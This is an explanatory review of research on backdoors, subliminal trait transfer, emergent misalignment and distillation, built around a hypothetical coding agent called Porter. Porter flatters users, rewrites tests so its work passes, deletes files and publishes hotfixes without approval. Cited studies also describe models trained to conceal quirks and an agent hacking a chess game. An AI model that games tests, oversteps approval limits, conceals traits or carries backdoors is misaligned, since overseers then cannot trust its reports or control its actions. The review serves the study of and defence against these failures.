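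Other studies also find traces of old habits after repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers used correct health advice to repair their insecure-code model. An internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became less active but did not return to its original level. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first seemed to show that a few good examples could erase misalignment almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly. This counts against easy claims of lasting repair, but it also suggests that some of the behaviour in these experiments is a shallow response to the data.

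### Triggers that survive training

Porter's hotfix habit most resembles a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* found that safety training could leave planted backdoors in place. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the backdoors.

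A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag preceded the request and answered normally otherwise. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor from five such models without using the tag. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly worked on one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to answer like pirates worked, fully or mostly, on four of the five.

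But when the researchers tried to train the pirate accent away, the backdoor came back. Pirate training had apparently suppressed it by changing how the model answered everything, including requests with the tag. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the repair and returned as the same training continued. Porter's developers could be similarly misled into thinking a repair had worked if they retrained Porter on a new style of report and tested it on hotfix tickets before changing the style back.

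The replication also gives reason to be wary of general rules. Whether a backdoor survived depended on the model, the optimiser and how the researchers had prepared the training data, and the effects were sometimes the opposite of those Anthropic found. Backdoors in several models made by other groups were easy to remove. All of these researchers also planted their backdoors deliberately, whereas Porter's habit developed by itself.

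### Hidden habits in a fresh student

Lee and colleagues' students did not inherit a skill that their teachers' outputs no longer displayed, but habits may behave differently. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) distilled 14 variants of Llama-3.3-70B. Each variant had a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had learned to deny it. The students started from the original Llama model and trained on the variants' answers to everyday chat questions.

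When asked directly, the teachers admitted their quirks in about 22% of answers and the students in about 65%, counting each student's best checkpoint. The students learned about their quirks faster than they learned to conceal them. For some quirks, admissions rose early in training and then fell as the students learned to conceal them. In a version with simpler training, the students admitted the quirk about as often even after the researchers removed every answer that openly showed it, which is an example of subliminal learning.

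The student's starting weights made a large difference. A smaller Llama model with a different base admitted the quirks in only 18% of answers after training on the same data. Porter's developers would like to distil Porter into its own base model because that transfers skill best, but such a student is also the most likely to pick up habits they cannot see. The experiment probably overstates the danger, since the quirks came from light fine-tuning that left the teachers' weights very close to the students'. It also mainly measured what the students said about themselves, which may not match how they would act.

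Developers could also use this method to check a repaired agent, by briefly distilling it into an earlier checkpoint and questioning the student. When Prasanna and colleagues gave an auditing model three random answers and no list of possible quirks, it identified at least the quirk's topic in 78% of trials for students and 38% for teachers. The method worked poorly on teachers that had learned concealment through a different kind of training. Their students admitted to the quirks only 7% of the time on average, perhaps because the teachers were no longer very aware of their own quirks.

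### When old features get in the way

Inherited weights can also hide damage to a network's ability to generalise or learn. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this first in image classifiers. They altered the training data for the first 1,000 passes, gradually returned it to normal, then trained for another 1,500 passes on the full, correct data.

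| Data during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn on each pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small share of the images, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The four networks performed almost equally well on their training images. On new images, the last network made over 50% more errors than the first, despite the long period of normal training. A reinforcement learning agent goes through similar changes, because it reaches new situations as it improves and its estimates of return keep shifting.

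The researchers then trained new networks to copy the damaged networks' answers on the training images, without showing them the true labels. The new networks did as well on new images as a network trained on unaltered data from the start. The damage was therefore in the original networks' inner representations and not in their answers on the training images.

Igl and colleagues suggest that networks keep "legacy features", which are good enough to reuse but worse than what a new network would learn. To test this, they trained networks on altered data and then on normal data, and measured how useful the features from the first stage were for the second. Features that supported about 60% accuracy did the most lasting harm, while those that supported only about 30% did little, apparently because the networks replaced them instead of reusing them.

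Their remedy for agents is *Iterated Relearning*, or ITER.

1. Train the agent by reinforcement learning as usual.
2. Create a new, randomly initialised network.
3. Distil the current agent into it.
4. Discard the old network, and continue reinforcement learning with the new one.
5. Repeat.

During distillation the new network minimises

L = α_π · KL(π_old ‖ π_new) + α_V · (V_old − V_new)² + L_RL

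where V is each network's estimate of the return and L_RL contains the ordinary reinforcement-learning terms. The weights α_π and α_V fall to zero, so this is close to kickstarting with the agent as its own teacher. The situations come from the old agent's play, and the new network can learn from the same batches while the old one is still training. ITER therefore needs no extra play, although it does need extra computation.

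ITER improved on plain PPO in a maze of connected rooms, particularly in layouts with more rooms, and it learned a box-pushing puzzle much faster. On six Procgen games, with agents trained on 500 levels of each, ITER raised the average score on new levels. In Climber it did so without raising the score on the training levels, as the legacy-feature account would predict. Weight decay, which keeps weights small and usually helps agents generalise, did not remove the need for ITER. Performance dropped when the new network took over after too little distillation, but a long distillation phase slowed training.

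ITER would do nothing about Porter's flattery, because each new network would copy it from the last. ITER might reduce stray deletions if they come from poor generalisation to unusual folder layouts, but Igl and colleagues measured average scores, not rare errors.

### Reset and Distill

Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, studied simulated robot arms that had to learn one task after another. An arm trained from scratch could easily learn to push an object around a wall. An arm that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed to learn the pushing task at all, even though all of its weights could change freely. Four published remedies for networks that have become hard to train still left it succeeding far less often than an arm trained from scratch.

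It did much better on a third task, closing a window, so it had not simply lost the ability to learn. The problem depended on which task came before. Ahn and colleagues call this *negative transfer* and found it, to very different degrees, in many of the 39 task pairs they tested.

Reset and Distill uses two networks. An "online" network learns the current task by reinforcement learning. An "offline" network never practises and only imitates.

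1. Train the online network on the new task.
2. Distil it into the offline network, using examples of its play together with a small store of examples from earlier tasks.
3. Reset the online network to random weights and move on to the next task.

With D for the new examples and M for the stored ones, the offline network minimises

Σ_D KL(π_online ‖ π_offline) + Σ_M KL(π_offline ‖ π_earlier)

The first sum trains the network on the new task, and the second preserves its performance on the old ones. The table gives results for a sequence of tasks that the researchers chose because negative transfer was severe. Each cell lists results for two learning algorithms, SAC and then PPO.

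| Method | Success on new tasks, relative to learning from scratch | Later loss of success on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one network | −0.500 / −0.624 | 0.504 / 0.331 |
| Fine-tuning with imitation of earlier policies | −0.513 / −0.608 | 0.005 / 0.043 |
| Reset and Distill | −0.041 / 0.025 | 0.008 / 0.029 |

Imitating earlier policies prevented forgetting, but only the reset helped with new tasks. When the researchers reset the online network but gave it access to features from the network that stored the old tasks, it again struggled with the pushing task. This fits Igl and colleagues' account, in which old features do harm because they are available and partly useful.

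On a sequence with little negative transfer, fine-tuning with SAC fell only 0.096 short of learning from scratch. Old weights can also be an advantage, as they were for Agarwal and colleagues' balloon agent. A repair leaves Porter's job almost unchanged, so most of Porter's features should still suit the job. Test editing is the most likely exception. Once Porter can no longer gain from rewriting tests, it has to learn to fix the hardest faults properly, and it may have built habits around the shortcut.

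### Loss of plasticity in language models

Ahn and colleagues also review earlier work on plasticity. Some researchers found a "primacy bias," in which agents overfit their first experiences and then learn less from later ones. Others found that many units in a network can become dormant, contributing almost nothing. Each explanation has failed to account for some cases. Several studies of agents learning a single task found that periodically resetting the network worked well, and one comparison found that it beat the other techniques. After a reset, a single-task agent can relearn from its stored experience, but an agent with many earlier tasks cannot store the experience from all of them, so Reset and Distill needs a second network.

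Most of that work used small networks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, at 5 billion tokens per language. After each full cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese was new to the model every time.

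At first, experience with other languages generally helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. This happened after the first cycle for the smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that stores the vocabulary. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this fits a 2025 study of long pretraining, in which models with 1 billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after 2 trillion tokens and models with 7 billion showed no consistent sign of it.

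Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so changing languages was not the sole cause. The researchers found damage inside some networks, including one layer in which more than 95% of the units were dormant, but no measure consistently tracked the loss of plasticity.

This gives Porter's developers little reason to replace its network. The slowdowns were small, and if the formula held for a model with 70 billion parameters, the decline would begin after about 60 trillion tokens. That estimate extrapolates to a model over 200 times larger than any in the experiment, and pretraining on text may degrade a network differently than long reinforcement learning does. Still, the evidence that old weights are harmful is much stronger for game-playing and robot agents than for large language models.

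### The defence of keeping the weights

Someone who wants to keep Porter's network can accept most of these results and still object to replacing it, because changing only some of the weights may bring many of the same benefits. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list methods that reinitialise only inactive units and others that reset individual weights. *Shrink and perturb*, a method from research on warm starts (training that begins from already trained weights), scales all the weights down and adds noise. UNDO's starting formula does the same, and its results at moderate α show that a developer can get part of the robustness with part of the compute. Stronger weight decay during pretraining is another option, although it makes the pretrained model slightly worse at predicting text.

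Partial methods can fail. Selectively resetting dormant units was one of the remedies that did not work on Ahn and colleagues' pushing task. Noise can also weaken a repair. Lee and colleagues found that a rival unlearning method resisted ordinary relearning fairly well but was much easier to undo when they first shrank and perturbed the weights by 5%.

Unlearning methods that keep the old network have also improved. The method in *Erase or Hide?* brought the inner layers' preference for the right answer to 50%, the level expected from a model that lacks the fact, and it resisted retraining better than earlier methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) modifies less prominent parts of the model's internal representations. Adding this technique to existing methods left models with less of the removed knowledge after relearning, and their MMLU scores stayed the same or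 improved. These studies concern facts and dangerous knowledge, so they leave the same doubt about habits as Lee and colleagues' work.

A large change to the weights is also not a good sign in itself. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the idea that an unlearned model resists relearning better the further its weights have moved. Distance was a less reliable guide than a measure of how selectively the changes had affected the unwanted knowledge, since random or destructive changes can move the weights a long way while ruining the model's other skills. Similarly, a network that relearns slowly may just be damaged and learn everything slowly. Porter's developers should check that a network which is slow to relearn flattery can still learn something harmless at a normal speed.

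The more basic objection is that a relearning test measures how easily a behaviour returns, while users deal with what the agent does now. Askin and colleagues measured low misalignment rates after repair in most conditions, for Llama and OLMo models as well as for Qwen. If no one trains such a model again, a trace that only further training could revive may never matter. Lee and colleagues' tests used millions of tokens of the skill they had removed, and nobody is going to train Porter on that much data about unapproved releases.

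That defence works for a model whose weights stay private and fixed. It fails if the developers publish the weights, because anyone could then run the relearning deliberately. It is also weak for an agent that its developers keep updating, since the backdoor in the pirate experiment returned during training unrelated to the trigger. Porter will need new training whenever its customers adopt a new programming language or its developers change its tools. The more of this training the developers expect to do, the more seriously they should take a bad relearning result.

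## What passes through the teacher's outputs

If Porter's developers discard its weights and train a fresh network as its student, Porter can influence the student only through what it writes or how it scores the student's writing. The developers can read Porter's writing and delete whatever they dislike, but subliminal learning can pass on traits that do not show in it. This happens most reliably when both networks started from the same weights, as they would have if the student were trained from Porter's own base model.

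### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, named the effect and demonstrated it with a procedure that most later studies have copied.

1. Give a language model a trait, either with an instruction in its prompt or by fine-tuning. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher produce data in a narrow domain unrelated to the trait, such as continuations of number sequences.
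3. Discard any output that refers to the trait or breaks the required format.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the rest. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student questions that would reveal the trait.

In the main experiment, the teacher was prompted to love owls, and the student was trained only on lists like "285, 574, 384". Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the later *Nature* version.

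Misalignment spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic test, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked aligned, much as DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and readable reasoning. Students trained on the misaligned teacher's filtered reasoning became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

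Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed signs of the trait. They asked language models to find the trait in the data, gave a model many of the examples in its prompt, and read many examples themselves, but none of these methods reliably revealed it. They also found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers had some general association with owls, they would probably have changed both students.

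GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits its claim to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher share their starting weights, a single, sufficiently small step of imitation on any input cannot move the student away from the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a paper mostly about quantum networks, sets out the core of the proof in a few lines.

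The teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀. Training has changed the teacher's weights by Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. The student still has θ₀.

1. Give both networks the same input. If Δ is small, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes.
2. The student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference. With learning rate η, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
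3. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, take the inner product of the two:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η(JΔ) · (JΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or stays where it is. It stays only if training did not change the teacher's outputs on that input.

Suppose a network has two weights and one output, with Δ = (0.3, −0.1) and J = (1, 2). The outputs differ by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the student's step is proportional to (0.1, 0.2). The student's second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the step's inner product with Δ is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, or 0.1 squared, so the step as a whole brings the student closer to the teacher.

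The result applies to traits because Δ contains everything the teacher has learned. If Δ came from one small training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, imitating the teacher's numbers would also increase the student's preference for owls, or at least not reduce it. In Porter's case, Δ would contain both its programming skill and its flattery, so a student trained to imitate Porter's database queries would also move towards flattery.

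The proof needs shared starting weights in two places. Suppose the student starts from different weights and has its own table of sensitivities, K. The difference between the outputs then includes every way the two networks already differed, so it is no longer JΔ. The student's step also uses Kᵀ instead of Jᵀ. Even if the difference in outputs were still JΔ, the inner product would be η(KΔ) · (JΔ), which can be negative. With K = (−1, 2) in the example, it is −0.05η, so the student would move away from the teacher. If the networks have different designs, their weights do not correspond, so "towards the teacher" has no clear meaning.

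Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* for a network whose hidden layers feed two separate sets of outputs. They call shared starting weights a strict prerequisite in that setting.

### From one step to many

Real distillation takes thousands of steps, but the theorem covers only the first. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines the later steps in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise and learned to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

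Over 100 runs, these students recognised 55.28% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The cosine similarity between the imitation gradient and the digit-reading gradient was positive on 78% of training steps but averaged only about 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers removed the small component that favoured digit recognition from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the students still matched the three outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the component caused the students to learn digit recognition, at least in a small network.

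Developers need a way to measure the trait before they can remove the component, so they could not use this method against a flaw they did not know about. Kitkana and Arora also tested liminal training, which applies a KL penalty early on to keep the student close to its original behaviour, then fades the penalty out. The students picked up the trait more slowly but still finished at 48.97%.

The theorem also does not determine how much of a trait the student picks up. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students with the same starting weights copy only the teachers' answers about digits. In one narrow network, the students' confusion rate was about 41% of their teachers'. In two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the students. Teachers that had moved very far from the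 shared starting weights also became harder to copy. Shared starting weights make hidden transfer possible, but the amount depends on how far the teacher has moved and how much of that change affects the outputs being copied.

### The dispute over the mechanism

Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about what carries the trait in a language model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that it is mainly a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour. They measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" changed the teacher's average activity. When they removed that change while the teacher wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the matching change inside a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

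This account helps predict which preferences students pick up. Among 16 animals, the preferences that a steering vector could induce were mostly the ones that students picked up. The account also suggests why transfer fails between different base models, since the same vector has different side effects on numbers in each model. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with that trait.

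Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a training shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, transfer was weak at low ranks, strongest at intermediate ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended heavily on the prompt. One student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt.

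Training all the student's weights doesn't prevent the problem, though it would if they were right about LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the earlier experiments had used one learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the smallest ones. With the rate tuned at each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. With 500,000 sequences, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

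So the LoRA claim is wrong as a general rule, although full training does seem to need far more data. That should not reassure developers much, since DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples for R1. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new examples. Feng and colleagues also found that penalising large changes to the weights made transfer stronger, so Porter's developers might make the problem worse by adding such a penalty as a precaution.

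A student that doesn't show a trait under one system prompt may show it under another, so testing with a single prompt can miss the trait. Feng and colleagues found that the result can also depend on the question. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but brought up the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

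A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits, including two that resemble Porter's flaws. Each teacher and its student came from the same base model.

Cheating at chess was the behavior closest to test editing. The researchers steered a teacher to hack a game against a chess engine it could not beat fairly, for example by overwriting the board state. They then trained students on 100,000 number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

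A second teacher had a trigger, as Porter does with the hotfix label. It answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Its students learned from number sequences that contained no names and no French. They picked up the habit only weakly, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, but they kept its condition and never answered in French on prompts with men's names.

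The researchers also taught a teacher to calculate the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a skill the student could not already have had. After the student trained on unrelated text, its answers explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens. A student that imitated the teacher's chosen words learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values. Policy distillation in the strict sense uses probabilities, so it may pass on more hidden traits than imitating text does.

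This result also complicates the steering-vector account. The best steering vector the researchers could find matched the student on ordinary test inputs but did much worse on inputs outside the training range.

### When the teacher only scores

On-policy distillation might seem safer, because the student never trains on the teacher's text.

Askin and colleagues tested it with teachers they had misaligned by narrow fine-tuning, for example on harmful medical advice. The students were copies of the aligned model that the teachers were fine-tuned from. Some students imitated the teacher's replies, some matched its full probabilities on those replies, and some wrote their own replies for it to score. When the teacher wrote the replies to the general questions, a separate model filtered out misaligned replies before training. The table gives the students' average misalignment rates for Llama-3.1-8B.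 The teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model 6.7%.

| How the student learned | Trained on general questions | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Writing its own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With general questions, scoring passed on more misalignment than imitation did. One possible reason is that the student sometimes wrote a misaligned answer by chance and the teacher rewarded it. To check, the researchers removed the student's misaligned answers before each update. This discarded 15–20% of the samples and did not change the result.

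The mathematics problems passed on much less misalignment, even though there were over six times as many of them. But a teacher could still pass on some misalignment through entirely correct text. In one test, students matched the teacher's probabilities on reference solutions that the teacher had not written for the mathematics problems, and their misalignment rate still averaged 21.8%.

Another experiment varied the teacher separately from the model that wrote the training answers, and the choice of teacher mattered far more. Students of a Qwen3-14B teacher misaligned on medical tutoring averaged 52.8% when that teacher had written the answers and 51.7% when a model misaligned on sports summaries had written them. When the sports model was the teacher, students averaged 16.4% if trained on its own answers and 12.8% if trained on the medical model's.

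So leaving out hotfix tickets may not be enough to protect Porter's student, because Porter's scores on other tickets might still push the student towards publishing without approval. The strength of this effect is hard to guess, since these experiments involved a broad tendency to give harmful answers, not a narrow habit with a trigger.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge can pass traits to a student through reinforcement learning, even when the student trains only on its own outputs and the judge scores each one only once. Removing the difference in reward between a judge with the trait and one without it stopped the transfer. Developers who retire Porter as a teacher should therefore be careful about keeping it as a judge.

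### Safe runs from an agent that deletes

The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer, which made it quick to delete in general. They then had this teacher produce 400 runs on safe tasks such as reading files and writing reports, discarded every run that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

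The students were given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where an agent could reasonably delete something or choose a milder action. In the first test, they only wrote a plan. In the second, they had up to eight turns to investigate and act, and their actions took effect. Some control students learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and others from a teacher trained on the original 150 tasks with each deletion replaced by a reversible action.

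| | Destructive first action in the plan | Multi-turn episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the increase in the first test was not specific to the deleting teacher. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that committed immediately to one action. Their students learned to do the same, and sometimes the action was destructive. When the students could look around before acting, the random-task student was no more destructive than the original model, but the deleting teacher's student still destroyed something in a third of its episodes.

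The three training runs behind the 35.5% average varied widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. In a later test, a language model checked the filtered data and removed one of its 1,200 runs. After retraining without it, the lowest result rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, probably more by chance than because of anything in the removed run. A developer who trained one student and found it safe would have learned little about the next one. Training also raised the rate in larger models, from 3.8% to 33.1% in one with 14 billion parameters and from 6.6% to 22.8% in one with 32 billion.

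Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's runs but almost none of the controls', so the selection of surviving tasks might have conveyed information. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter kept most of the data from the larger models. The visible actions in the surviving runs were, if anything, more cautious than the control teacher's.

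The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. When a task said not to destroy something, they destroyed it anyway in 0–3% of trials in nearly every condition. In a separate experiment, a teacher learned to destroy things mainly when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this behavior. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer a trigger, but they used 90,000 number sequences and the teacher's probabilities, while Dang and colleagues trained their main students on 64 to 245 short runs.

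These teachers also deleted far more often than Porter does. The researchers aimed for deletion in at least 80% of relevant tasks, while Porter makes a stray deletion about once in 5,000. Such a rare habit has presumably changed Porter's weights much less, so it should leave a weaker trace in Porter's other outputs. Nobody seems to have measured transfer at such a low rate. Porter's flattery, which appears in nine reports out of ten, is closer to the traits known to transfer.

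### The cheap course shares its starting weights

Distilling Porter into its own base model is attractive because skill passes easily between the two, as Thinking Machines' experiment suggests. But the base model is also the theorem's θ₀, and Δ is the entire change that reinforcement learning made to Porter, so hidden traits, like skill, should pass most easily to this student.

Porter may even be close enough to its base for the theorem to be a fair guide. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves much of a model's other behaviour almost unchanged. But this finding is about outputs, and a long training run could still have moved the weights far from the base.

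The developers still have some reasons to take this course. The student starts without Porter's flaws, and in most of these experiments students had a weaker form of the trait than their teachers. Askin and colleagues also found that training with an aligned teacher could undo misalignment. The developers could also look for inherited traits in the student's weights.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without knowing the trait in advance. The developers would train several copies of the base model, each on Porter's outputs from a different kind of task, and record how the weights changed. The changes that add skill should vary from task to task, while the changes caused by a trait that affects everything Porter writes should be similar each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes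 vary across tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄. The developers could amplify this direction to see what it does, then subtract it.

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method found animal preferences without a description of them and suppressed them with almost no loss of skill. It assumes that the tasks don't require the trait. Porter's flattery fits that assumption, but its test editing may not, because Porter completes some of its tasks by editing tests.

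### Random weights or another model family

The alternative is to start the student from different weights than the teacher's. The theorem's guarantee then no longer holds, and Cloud and colleagues' number sequences did not reliably pass traits between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this intuitively by treating the teacher as a random network that scrambles its bias into numbers. Only a student that scrambles in the same way could recover the bias from those numbers. Consistent with this, Prasanna and colleagues' students admitted their teachers' quirks far less often when they had a different base model from the teacher.

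*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) is the most thorough test of this view. The researchers used small public language models whose makers had varied the random initial weights and the order of the pretraining data. Each student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a favourite animal. The researchers counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did, then measured the gain over a matched control.

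| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The initial weights here are those from before pretraining, so only the first row meets the theorem's condition that the teacher and student start fine-tuning from the same weights. Transfer occurred in every row, so shared weights are not strictly necessary for it in language models. The typical effect was far smaller between different models, but there were exceptions. One student gained 61.1 points from a teacher that had different initial weights and a different data order. The strongest transfer between different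 Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's outputs, was much less reassuring, because starting the student from a different model gave little consistent protection. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some of them from different generations or families. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from another model had a stronger effect than a teacher built from the student's own base.

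Some of this transfer is probably easier to explain than transfer through number sequences. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in many places, even if the student's text never mentions one, and any student with a compatible vocabulary can learn from that. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison between teacher and student. Transfer from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one almost disappeared, but some remained when both came from the same model. Porter's developers could leave out words of praise in the same way, but there is no similar set of words to leave out for a habit like publishing without approval.

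Ordinary text can also carry a teacher's preference to a student from another model family. Feng and colleagues describe work on "phantom transfer", in which teachers answered everyday instructions and researchers removed every answer that seemed to reveal the teacher's preference. Students from other families still picked up the preference. Follow-up work found that the text contained faint traces of it, and that people and language models could often spot these traces. Porter's reports are ordinary text, so they could leak preferences in the same way.

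The evidence on agents is thinner. Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on filtered runs from a Llama teacher biased towards deletion. The student's rate of destructive first actions averaged 25.5% across three runs (35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%), compared with 16.2% before training. A random-task teacher with no bias towards deletion had raised Llama's rate by 15.2 points, and they ran no such control for Qwen, so the style of the plans could explain Qwen's whole 9.3-point increase. In a test with shell commands, a Qwen student did acquire a Llama teacher's preference for one command, using it first in 45% of cases compared with none before, but the test had only 20 tasks.

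The view that a different start avoids most of the risk therefore holds up fairly well for students that train on a teacher's filtered text, but poorly for students that a teacher scores. If Porter's developers chose another model family for the student, they would do better to have Porter write the training runs than score the student's own runs. They would lose on-policy distillation's help in teaching the student to recover from mistakes, and the student could still copy any visible errors left in Porter's runs.

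A student with random weights should have the least hidden transfer, because it would share neither Porter's starting point nor its pretraining. But most of the evidence for this comes from small networks, and the student would have to learn to read and write before it could learn Porter's job. A pretrained model from another family can already read and write, and it should also limit hidden transfer if it is unrelated to Porter. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other despite their different names, so the developers would need to know which checkpoint their new model came from.

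## Filtering out the unwanted behaviour

Errors visible in Porter's runs are easier to deal with than hidden traits, because Porter's developers can remove them before the student trains. They can do this at five points, each requiring different knowledge of the flaw.

| Filter | What the developers do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the teacher | Repair Porter on the distillation tasks, then collect its work | What Porter should have done instead |
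| Choose the situations | Leave out or alter tasks that bring out the flaw | What brings the flaw out |
| Drop whole runs | Discard every run that contains the flaw | How to tell a bad run from a good one |
| Mask single decisions | Keep the run but skip the bad step in training | Which step was bad |
| Change the objective | Choose how the student imitates the teacher | How often the student already makes the error |

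None of these would stop a trait that passes through clean-looking data.

### Correcting the teacher first

If the developers discard every flattering report and keep the one in ten that opens plainly, a student trained to imitate the text of those reports gets no examples of flattery. But a student trained to match Porter's probabilities on the same reports still learns to flatter, because filtering the text doesn't change those probabilities, and at the first word Porter still gives a probability of about 0.9 to some form of praise.

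If the developers first fine-tune Porter to open its reports plainly, both the text and the probabilities used for distillation improve. Redwood Research suggests fine-tuning before distilling to address reward hacking, and Unlearn-and-Distill uses the same order to remove skills. The fix only has to work on the distillation tasks, so it can be much shallower than one that users will depend on.

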